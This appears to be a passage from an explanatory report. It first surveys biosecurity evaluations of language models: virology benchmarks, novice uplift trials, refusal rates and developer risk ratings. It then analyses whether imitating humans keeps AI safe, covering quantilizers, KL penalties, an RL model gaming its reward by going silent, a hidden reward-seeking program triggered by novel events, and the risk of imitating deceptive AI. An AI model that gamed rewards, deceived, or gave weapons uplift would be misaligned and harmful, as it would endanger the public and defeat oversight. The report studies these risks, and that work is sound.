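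SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how SecureBio built the test. It recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (almost six years on average), and 68 of them contributed over 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process. SecureBio dropped the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322, including 221 with an image.

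SecureBio also left out material it considered too hazardous, and the remaining questions cover standard methods that researchers use every day for harmless purposes. A high score therefore means a model can help with difficult virology, which is only one of the things a weapons project would need.

To measure how well specialists do, SecureBio asked virologists which areas they knew best and gave each one questions from those areas. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. On average, they got 22.1% right.

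Some later reports give the experts' score as 21.1% because they use a different set of questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* tested models on the 107 text-only questions in a revised version of the test from July 2026, and the experts scored 21.1% on those.

Both scores are low partly because of the marking. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Suppose a question has seven statements, and someone judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is only 21%. For someone who judges each statement correctly 91% of the time, it is 52%:

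$$0.8^7 \approx 0.21 \qquad\qquad 0.91^7 \approx 0.52$$

A model that scores 52% might therefore make a little under half as many mistakes as an expert who scores 21%, which is a big advantage but smaller than it appears from the scores.

### Scores in 2026

Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. OpenAI's o3 later scored 43.8% on the whole test and outperformed 94% of the virologists on the questions each of them had answered. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and outperformed every virologist.

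The table compares experts with models on this test and three others from SecureBio. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work with viruses that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory methods, and World-Class Biology requires written answers based on very rare knowledge. The OpenAI results come from the GPT-5.5 assessment and from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

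| Test | Experts | Beam | Best of 13 open-weight models | Recent OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 21–22% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | about 54% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) | 64.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | about 60% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

The virology scores aren't strictly comparable, because the open-weight models answered only the text questions in the revised test. The scores listed may also omit the highest one. LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test* lists 61% for xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking, but SecureBio had not recorded a score that high by April 2026, and the figure may cover only some of the questions. Developers have also released stronger models since GPT-5.6 Sol.

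Refusals can make a model look less knowledgeable than it is. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions about human pathogens. It did better than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered, though those may have been easier.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, do about as well as OpenAI's on practical questions about viruses, but the best of them scores about 20 points lower on World-Class Biology. Developers of open models therefore seem to find the rarest knowledge harder to reproduce than the ability to troubleshoot an experiment.

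### Why a model can beat a specialist

A model with some knowledge of every area of virology would easily beat a specialist on questions from the whole subject. SecureBio avoided this unfair comparison by matching the questions to each expert's speciality. But a model can still benefit from breadth within a speciality, because it has learned from many people who work in it, while each virologist has mostly learned from a few laboratories.

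The correct answer to each question is the one that several virologists agreed on. SecureBio was surprised by how often individual experts missed this answer and how often models gave it. It attributes this to the wisdom of the crowd, since the training data contains the experience of hundreds of specialists, scattered across papers, forums and patents.

To see how much pooling could help, suppose specialists each judge a statement correctly 80% of the time, make mistakes independently, and decide on each statement by majority vote. The last column gives the group's chance of judging all seven statements in a question correctly.

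| Specialists voting | Correct on each statement | Correct on the whole question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 21% |
| 3 | 90% | 46% |
| 5 | 94% | 66% |

The best models score 52% to 56%, which is between the scores of groups of three and five ordinary specialists. A model could therefore beat nearly every virologist without having learned from an exceptional one, unless specialists tend to share the same misconceptions. The chess networks similarly beat the weak players they learned from.

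Virologists normally pool their knowledge too, by asking one another for help. SecureBio's article describes how a PhD student with a failed experiment would show it to several colleagues. The test didn't allow this, so it shows that a model can beat a specialist working alone, but not that it can beat a good laboratory. But for someone with no colleagues to ask, a model that answers like a small group of specialists may be more useful than one that imitates a single brilliant virologist.

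Pooling is a less convincing explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's 68% on World-Class Biology. According to SecureBio, only a handful of specialists in the world have the knowledge it tests, so on most questions few ordinary biologists would have an informed answer to pool. The score is therefore better evidence that a model can reproduce the knowledge of rare experts, or work out answers that few people know. But the questions cover advanced biology in general, so the score doesn't measure knowledge of weapons.

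All these tests become harder to interpret as models improve. SecureBio noticed several cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. The models may be wrong, but if they are right, they still lose marks on a test that uses expert consensus as the answer key.

### Beginners with a model at a computer

A model's knowledge helps a beginner only if the beginner can get it out of the model and recognise a good answer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight sets of biology problems in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, psychology and film, answered the written questions, alternating between using the internet alone and using it with leading models from the first half of 2025. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically each did one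 longer task, either with or without the models.

Access to models raised accuracy from roughly 5% to 17%, multiplying the odds of a right answer by about 4. Beginners with models outscored experts without them on three of the four sets the experts answered. The table gives the scores on two of those three sets and on the exception, molecular biology.

| Test | Beginners with the internet only | Beginners with models | Experts without models |
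|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular biology | not given | 25.3% | 32.5% |

The comparison with experts favours the beginners, who had up to an hour and a half for each question, at least three times as long as the experts. The study also didn't test experts using models, so it shows how much a model can improve a beginner's performance, but not whether the beginner would still do worse than a specialist using the same model.

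Beginners using the models often did worse than the models alone. On molecular biology, the models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of the beginners who used them. More than 80% of participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure what to do when models gave conflicting answers. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The beginners evidently added little expertise of their own, and they sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

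The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Beginners with models scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. But some participants found the full questions online, so they may not have outperformed the model by reasoning.

Models also made no clear difference in the longest exercise, a multi-step virology design problem that took up to 13 hours. Beginners scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants therefore mainly had to read rather than search for information. If they are right, much of the models' help on other problems came from finding and explaining the right source. But the exercise is weak evidence, because it had only about 15 participants and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

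The models' safeguards did little to prevent this. Of the participants with access to models, 89.6% gave no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards.

### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a model's advice can make up for missing tacit knowledge. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

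The researchers assigned 77 participants at random to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received no instruction except safety training and a four-hour lesson on using language models. They had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together modelled producing a virus, including which materials and equipment to use. They could try each task as often as they liked.

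| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Grew cells successfully, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The margin of error for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three-quarters.

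Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that access to language models makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, meaning no effect, but they estimated an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had succeeded.

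The records of partial progress also suggest a small benefit. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. That group also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner.

The models in this trial were from the same generation as those that helped beginners beat experts on computer-based tasks. One likely reason the results differ is that participants in the laboratory had more time. A beginner with a search engine may not find the right answer in an hour and a half, but over eight weeks the same person can watch videos, make mistakes and try again. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. If people can eventually find most of what they need on the internet, a model may help them find it sooner without greatly changing how many finish.

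A written test also gives the beginner a well-described problem. In a laboratory, people first have to notice that something has gone wrong and then describe it, which SecureBio concedes takes some familiarity with the subject. Over the eight weeks, participants who used models came to think less highly of them, while the internet-only group became more convinced that models would have helped.

Whether newer models would help more depends on what held the participants back. If they mainly lacked hands-on practice, better answers would help only a little. But in one of the core tasks the models often gave wrong information, including about which materials to order, and a more accurate model could fix that. Reflection, the company that makes Beam, is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models.

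Five people in the internet-only group, all with almost no experience, completed the core tasks without a teacher or a language model. This weakens the case for relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. However, they had eight weeks of free access to a well-stocked laboratory, which would be hard for most people to arrange in secret.

### Planning a whole project

Someone who can carry out each experiment still has to choose a workable approach, put the steps in order and notice when the plan is failing. Before releasing Beam, Reflection tested whether models could help beginners with this part of the work. Twenty people without scientific training each had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, using only the model they were given. An expert marked each plan against 14 requirements.

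| Model | Participants | Scored zero | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 10 | 9 | 0.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 10 | 8 | 6.6 |

Most people got nothing right, which supports Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives beginners material help. But one person using Kimi K3 scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. In a study of misuse, an exceptional user matters more than the average one, because a single successful attempt could do great harm. With only ten people per group, the true share of people who could do this well could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Nobody tested the plan in a laboratory, so it may not have worked. The trial also had no group that used only the internet, so it can't measure how much either model added.

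Experts can get more planning help than beginners can. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. Given a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched those in an actual unpublished follow-up study, which it presumably had no access to. But it also misinterpreted a paper and kept producing arguments for its mistaken reading until an expert pointed out the error, which a beginner might not have noticed.

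SecureBio's experts reached a similar view of GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave them meaningful help with work that could also be misused, but they had to make up for its limited judgement and perspective. It did well on tasks done entirely on a computer. When asked to rebuild published AI tools for biology from the papers describing them, it recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. In a separate protein-design exercise, it refused the highest-level planning steps, so that exercise doesn't show how well it can plan.

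Planning one scientific project is also much easier than running a weapons programme. The historical programmes that Ouagrham-Gormley studied struggled to manage people and share knowledge between teams, and none of these tests measure those abilities.

### How developers rate their own models

The companies that make these models publish their own judgements of the biological risk. These are self-assessments, and the companies use different standards.

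OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* treats GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna as "High" in biological and chemical risk, so OpenAI added safeguards. It gave the August 2026 versions of Sol and Luna the same rating. After the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology requests and correctly answered 99% of harmless ones. The best systems refuse over 90% of the high-risk requests.

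Reflection rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", although Beam scores close to GPT-5.6 Sol on the virology test. Reflection bases the rating on whether releasing Beam makes the world more dangerous than it already is with comparable open-weight models available. By that standard, a model could know more than most virologists and still get the lowest rating if similar models had come out first. If every developer reasoned this way, open models could become steadily more dangerous without any single release counting as a large increase in risk.

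Anthropic treats several of its models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. Its higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that could replace the extremely specialised experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 does not cross this threshold, mainly because the model fell short in strategic judgement, original ideas and reliable technical guidance. That judgement depends heavily on a small number of experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. Anthropic has not disclosed any outside assessment of these risks for Mythos 5.1.

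Anthropic gives its less capable models milder ratings. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not exceed the company's most capable model in this or other dangerous areas. Anthropic thinks Claude Sonnet 5 could give only limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop biological weapons, but says it is uncertain about this.

Anthropic's two thresholds, one for help with known weapons and one for help with novel weapons, correspond roughly to the parts of expert skill that models reproduce and the parts they don't. Help with a known weapon depends largely on knowledge that many specialists already have, and models can combine what specialists have recorded well enough to beat most of them on written troubleshooting questions. Designing a novel weapon would depend more on judgement and planning, where models can do part of an expert's work but an expert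 still has to catch their mistakes. A language model can't do the hands-on work, and the best available trial suggests that in 2025 advice from models gave beginners at most a modest advantage in the laboratory.

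## Is behaviour safe because it is typical of humans?

Most people never cause a disaster, so a model that behaves like people should hardly ever cause one either. This argument needs three premises:

1. People cause catastrophes so rarely that the risk is acceptable.
2. The model performs each kind of act about as often as people do.
3. The risk stays low even when users steer the model, run it millions of times, and run it faster than any person can work.

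Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a version of the argument limited to human extinction. They point out that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did so would accept extinction. An advanced imitator should be hard to tell apart from a human, which would not be true of a model that took control and then let humanity die out. They don't apply this argument to reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider a real extinction risk.

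Cohen's earlier post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, proposed using imitations of people to stop anyone from building dangerous AI, and called the idea "pretty safe". It listed as advantages that the imitations could run much faster than a person thinks and that there could be very many of them. Both are also reasons the third premise might fail.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) say that text written only by humans, even relatively rare humans, is likely to be fairly safe.

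One commenter on Cohen and Hutter's paper objected that some people would have taken control of humanity if they had been able to. If so, we can't infer much from history about what an imitator would do with abilities that no human has had. Another commenter pointed out that some people do want mass death. A third replied that such people couldn't afford to train a leading model, since Google's Gemini had cost $630 million. But they may not need to train one, because conditioning an existing model may be enough to make it imitate a rare kind of author.

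### How far conditioning can raise a risk

Let $A$ be a harmful act and let $E$ be the event that a user conditions on, such as success at a task. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$P(A \mid E) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } E)}{P(E)} \le \frac{P(A)}{P(E)}$$

The inequality holds because $A$ and $E$ can't happen together more often than $A$ happens at all. Conditioning on $E$ therefore multiplies the probability of any act by at most $1/P(E)$. In the earlier example where 2.48% of authors succeed, conditioning on one success could multiply a risk by at most about 40.

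A *quantilizer* is an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of a trusted base distribution, such as the acts a person would be likely to choose. Here $E$ is the event that an act scores in the top fraction $q$, so $P(E) = q$ and the limit is $1/q$. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to agents that always choose the highest-scoring act. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), she showed that the expected cost of relying on a quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution when $q$ is 0.1, and at most 100 times when $q$ is 0.01. This follows from the limit because expected cost is the sum of each act's cost multiplied by its probability. If no probability grows more than tenfold and no cost is negative, the sum can't grow more than tenfold. *How useful is quantilization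 for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that the limit on probabilities also holds for an act exactly on the cut-off.

A program can get a similar effect by drawing $N$ answers and keeping the best one. It can keep $A$ only if at least one of the $N$ draws was $A$, so the probability that it keeps $A$ is at most $N \times P(A)$. For $N = 100$, this is the same limit as for a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$.

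Return-conditioned imitation follows the same rule. If a user asks for a return in the top 5% of those in the data, an exact model acts as a quantilizer with $q = 0.05$, and no act becomes more than 20 times as likely as it is in the data. If 1% of authors fit a persona, conditioning on that persona multiplies any risk by at most 100. A real network only estimates how those authors would behave, and its errors can push a risk above the limit. No limit applies when a user requests a return that nobody in the data earned.

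Suppose that people commit some catastrophic act once in a million attempts. Conditioning with $q = 0.01$ raises this probability to at most one in 10,000, so we would expect up to 10 catastrophes in 100,000 runs. Without conditioning, we would expect 0.1 in 100,000 runs, but 10 in ten million. Running a model often enough can therefore make a rare act likely to occur, even if the model imitates people perfectly.

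These figures are upper bounds, not predictions. By Bayes' rule, conditioning multiplies the risk by exactly $P(E \mid A)/P(E)$, where $P(E \mid A)$ is the share of catastrophic acts that meet the condition. The table shows how the risk changes with that share when the condition is a score in the top 1%.

| Share of catastrophic acts that score in the top 1% | Change in risk | Expected catastrophes in 100,000 runs |
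|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 times higher | 10 |
| 10% | 10 times higher | 1 |
| 1% | None | 0.1 |
| 0% | Falls to zero | 0 |

Whether conditioning on high scores makes a model more dangerous therefore depends on how well catastrophic acts score. If the score is profit, selecting for high scores would probably remove many disasters caused by incompetence but keep very lucrative frauds.

### Selecting at every step

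The ceiling rises quickly when a program selects repeatedly within one task. If it applies $q = 0.1$ separately at each of six steps, the probability of a particular sequence can rise tenfold each time, or a millionfold in total. The ceiling on the probability of the one-in-a-million catastrophe is then 1, so it no longer limits the risk.

The risk gets that high only if the catastrophe requires a particular combination of six acts and each act scores in the top tenth. If the harm at each step depends only on the act at that step, total expected harm can rise at most tenfold. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalises quantilizers to tasks with many steps, building on a similar assumption that costs are independent. But many serious harms come from combinations of steps that are each harmless alone. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

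Developers already have programs that select among a model's replies at every step. In the persuasion experiments, one program chose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. Over five turns, choosing from 12 replies can make a particular conversation up to $12^5$, or about 250,000, times as likely. The conversations may have been safe, but we can't infer that from how the model behaves without the selection.

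Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar problem with chaining separate runs of a model. They consider asking a model to predict a year of research, then giving the result to a new run as if it already existed. A year's worth of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so each added run makes the imagined situation stranger and weakens the guarantee.

### Harm a user requests and harm a model starts

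The bound is useful only when the condition is fairly common, but a prompt can be extremely rare. Suppose that one document in 100 million opens with a request for help with a serious crime, and that one in a billion contains such a request followed by competent help. Conditioning on the request multiplies the second probability by 100 million, from one in a billion to 10%. A model can therefore satisfy the bound and still give competent help in response to one such request in ten, even though the harmful text is very rare overall.

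The safety of typical behaviour therefore matters much more for harm that a model starts unasked than for harm that a user requests. People doing ordinary office jobs very rarely set out to cause a catastrophe. If the prompt describes such a job, a good imitator should be about as safe as they are, unless people run it so many times that even a tiny risk adds up.

When a user asks a model to do something harmful, we need to know how people respond to such requests. Most would probably refuse, and a model that imitated them faithfully would usually refuse too. But the user also chooses the context, which can make the model more likely to imitate the minority who would comply. The public's main protections are then the developer's safeguards and any gaps in the model's skill.

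Cohen and Hutter's argument concerns a model that takes control of humanity on its own initiative. A model could fully meet their standard of safety and still give a competent answer to someone planning an attack. Even for harm that nobody requested, post-training can make the argument less reassuring, as the experiments on emergent misalignment showed.

### The trade-off between power and safety

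The bound limits useful acts as strictly as harmful ones. If people make some scientific discovery once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ makes it at most once in 10,000. To make it half the time, the model would have to condition on an event at most two in a million likely, and the bound would then also allow a 50% chance of an equally rare catastrophe.

Jermyn, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, describes this trade-off in three stages:

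- A model that imitates a random good person is about as safe as that person, and no more able.
- Prompting it to be a "good and extremely capable person" can bring out the best human performance. It also raises the odds of a bad outcome, for example if the model plays a biologist whose beneficial invention makes engineered pandemics more likely.
- Sampling many times and keeping the best answer can go further still. The model might then imitate a biologist too brilliant to exist, or a real one on the best day of their life. It might also imitate a deceptive AI that is pretending to be a biologist.

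Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. It also requires a lot of computation, since finding an answer in the top 1% takes about a hundred samples.

The safety guarantee necessarily weakens as power grows, but the actual risk may not rise, because a test may give high scores to discoveries and low scores to catastrophes. One reply to Jermyn argued that this statistical trade-off is probably unimportant and that the larger danger is a base distribution that was never safe. According to MIRI, Taylor also proposed a way to gain power in one restricted domain without a proportional increase in risk. Jermyn could not see how that avoids the trade-off.

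Carey identifies another weakness in the guarantee, which arises when people do good that the score doesn't count. Suppose half of all workers are careful, earn average scores and prevent 100 units of uncounted harm each. The other half cut corners, earn high scores and cause 100 units each. The average uncounted harm is zero. A naive use of the bound would predict that a quantilizer taking the top half by score causes at most twice the average, which is still zero. But this quantilizer imitates only the people who cut corners, so it causes 100 units of harm each time. Carey proves that if there is no limit on either uncounted harm or uncounted good, plain imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

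Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with badly chosen scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, when the aim was to stay up and travel. An agent trained by reinforcement learning leaned forward and fell over. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did much better than plain imitation, even though the top 1% of the 3,835 recorded attempts is only about 38. Less selective quantilizers barely improved on imitation. In the other two tasks, a car on a hill and a pinball game, quantilizers beat reinforcement learning but did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball game, not to the hopping task, where quantilizers improved on imitation.

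### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models rarely use quantilizers. More often they train a model by reinforcement learning and penalise it for moving away from the imitator it started as. The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the imitator, $\pi$ is the trained model, and divergence is measured in *nats*. If the trained model conditions on an event $E$, every act that meets the condition becomes $1/P(E)$ times as likely, so the divergence is $\ln(1/P(E))$. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ is 4.6 nats from its base distribution. A budget of 10 nats lets a model always do something that the imitator does once in 22,026 attempts.

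In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that keeping a model close to an imitator doesn't keep it close to the people being imitated. Suppose people would never perform some act, but the imitator's training data can't rule it out, so the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A model that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do.

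An imitator is least certain in situations that its training data doesn't cover. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that explains how people have behaved so far.
2. Add an instruction to pursue the highest reward as soon as some specified event happens for the first time.
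3. Until that event, the new program makes the same predictions as the old one, so no amount of past data can count against it.
4. The imitator therefore has to give it some weight. The new program loses only a factor of two for each extra bit of length.
5. When the event happens, a reinforcement learning agent can act as the new program predicts. It uses up some of its divergence budget at the start, and after that the imitator expects it to continue.

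If the added instruction took 20 bits (a real one would be longer), the new program would have about a millionth of the old one's weight, and switching to it would incur a penalty of about 14 nats. The penalty depends on how simply the reward and the triggering event can be described, not on how safe the people were. More training data helps only by making simple new events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

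"RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" tests part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. One copy of Mixtral played a teacher and another played a student in conversation with it. The teacher's reward was how positive each of the student's replies sounded, and an empty reply counted as neutral. When training allowed the teacher to diverge from the original model by 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. With a limit of 10 nats, it did so less reliably. In both cases, much of the allowed divergence came from the teacher's first few empty replies, after which silence was the expected continuation.

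Another language model judged the original Mixtral's conversations better than the 10-nat version's 84.7% of the time and better than the 20-nat version's 88.7% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. If they are right, the trained model was further from human behaviour than its 10-nat distance from the imitator implied. Making the conversations longer without increasing the budget did not make silence less frequent, so a small average divergence per word gives little reassurance about a long task.

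However, the behaviour in the experiment was silence, which is far from catastrophic. The experiment confirms that a model can use a small budget to switch to simple behaviour that people rarely show. It doesn't confirm the more worrying part of the theory, that strategies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple enough to reach in this way. The proof also relies on an ideal imitator that is impossible to build.

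Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It would assign each act the lowest probability given by any plausible explanation of human behaviour, and it would ask a person for help when the explanations differ too much. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, a system that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the people it imitates. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and it might often have to ask for help.

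*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) identifies a different problem, in which a model stays close to the imitator and earns a very high average reward without being any more useful. This can happen when the errors in a reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are fairly common. A few outputs then receive enormous rewards by mistake, and the model can raise its average by producing them slightly more often. Conditioning on high reward leads to a similar result. The failure doesn't occur when errors are *light-tailed* and unrelated to true quality. Tests of two open reward models were consistent with light tails, but the errors were probably related to quality.

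### Imitating something other than people

An imitator may also learn the wrong decision process even when its training data is right. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that a flexible model trained on human decisions should learn something like the planning that produced them, but probably won't learn it exactly. For example, a person might plan only a limited distance ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit. Krueger is uncertain how much this matters and accepts that the model's mistakes might be fairly harmless.

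In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen argued that a dangerous planner would predict dangerous behaviour, so training should rule it out as an explanation of the data, which contains no such behaviour. Krueger called this a very good argument, but suggested that a neural network might discover planning in general before it learned the human limits on planning, and would be dangerous in between.

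Cohen's later theorem shows that the data would not rule out a dangerous planner that behaves like a person until something new happens. This is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's belief that imitators are probably safe, because such planners have little weight in the imitator and ordinary sampling would rarely produce their behaviour. Reinforcement learning is more dangerous because it searches for whatever behaviour earns the most reward, even if the imitator gives that behaviour little weight.

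Hubinger and colleagues worry more about the training data, because some text on the internet now comes from AI systems, and asking for outstanding work makes it more likely that the model will imitate one of those systems. For example, an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer.

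Suppose that AI systems write 1% of the text on some subject and produce work of a certain quality once in 100 attempts, while people produce it once in a million. Then about 99% of such work comes from AI. A model asked for work of that quality would mostly imitate AI systems, so the record of human behaviour would no longer be evidence of its safety. The model might still be safe, since most AI authors may be harmless, but Hubinger and colleagues fear that a sufficiently capable model would sometimes imitate a deceptive AI system. One policy they consider is never using conditioning to ask a model for more than a human would be likely to produce.

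If each run has an independent probability $p$ of imitating a deceptive AI, a user can make only about $1/p$ runs before expecting one such case. If the model is instead certain about who wrote a given kind of text, either all of the runs are safe or none are, so making more runs adds no risk.

### Experts who mean no harm

Most experts use their skills for good, so selecting for skill need not select for harm. In the earlier example, one author in a hundred was skilled, one in a thousand wanted to do serious harm, and the two traits were independent. The share of skilled authors who wanted to do serious harm was therefore also one in a thousand. This is a good reason not to fear experts more than other people when the harm is something nobody asked for.

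But the share of authors who are skilled and mean harm rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, a hundredfold increase and the most the bound allows. A million independent runs would then include about a thousand such authors. If one fixed character were copied a million times instead, there would be a 99.9% chance that no copy had both traits and a 0.1% chance that they all did. Testing the character before copying it could lower that risk, unless its bad behaviour appeared only in situations the tests left out.

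When a user intends harm, the good intentions of the experts in the training data protect people only if the model has also learned when those experts would refuse to help.

### Harm that societies survived

Human experts have built terrible weapons and committed enormous frauds, and societies have survived them. One participant in the discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper argued that past deaths from terrorism imply an astronomically low chance that a terrorist attack will cause human extinction.

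A longer record without catastrophes is stronger evidence of safety. If $N$ independent attempts have produced no catastrophe, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/N$. Suppose 10 million experts have worked in a dangerous field and none has caused a catastrophe. The rate is then probably below three per 10 million careers. If copies of a model did as much work as 100 million such careers, a rate that low could still produce up to 30 catastrophes.

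The calculation also assumes that the model works under the same conditions as the experts did. People need sleep, can attend to only a few things at once, and often have to recruit others who may object or report them. A model can imitate what a person would do at each moment without those limits. Similarly, the persuasion models gained their advantage over debaters largely from speed and volume. One participant in the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?* worried that people themselves may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. An imitator that worked a thousand times faster than any human would always be in such circumstances.

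Human survival is also a low standard for safety. The participant who thought extinction so unlikely acknowledged that six billion deaths would be terrible, but noted that they would still be far from extinction. An argument that rules out only extinction is compatible with almost every harm that governments try to prevent.

### Defenders with the same experts

Defenders can usually get the same expertise from a model as attackers can. A bank can use the model to look for weaknesses in its own network, and a public health agency can use it to plan for an outbreak. The participant who cited terrorism deaths also argued that the balance between offence and defence is what matters, and that terrorists' share of the world's resources has been shrinking. If both sides gain equally from a model, the number of successful attacks need not rise.

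Copying makes this balance harder to maintain. If defenders stop 99% of attacks, 100 attempts lead to one success. If models raise the number of attempts to 100,000, defenders must stop 99.999% to keep it at one. They may manage that when a single fix blocks many attacks, as a software update can, but it will be harder when each person must be protected separately, as with vaccination.

Speed can help both attackers and defenders, but defenders often depend on slower processes. A model might find a flaw in hospital software within minutes, but the hospital still has to test the repair and schedule its installation. Defenders can offset this by getting access to a new model first, but only until attackers can use an equally capable one. The intrusion tests described earlier are poor evidence about which side benefits more, because no human security team was defending the simulated networks.
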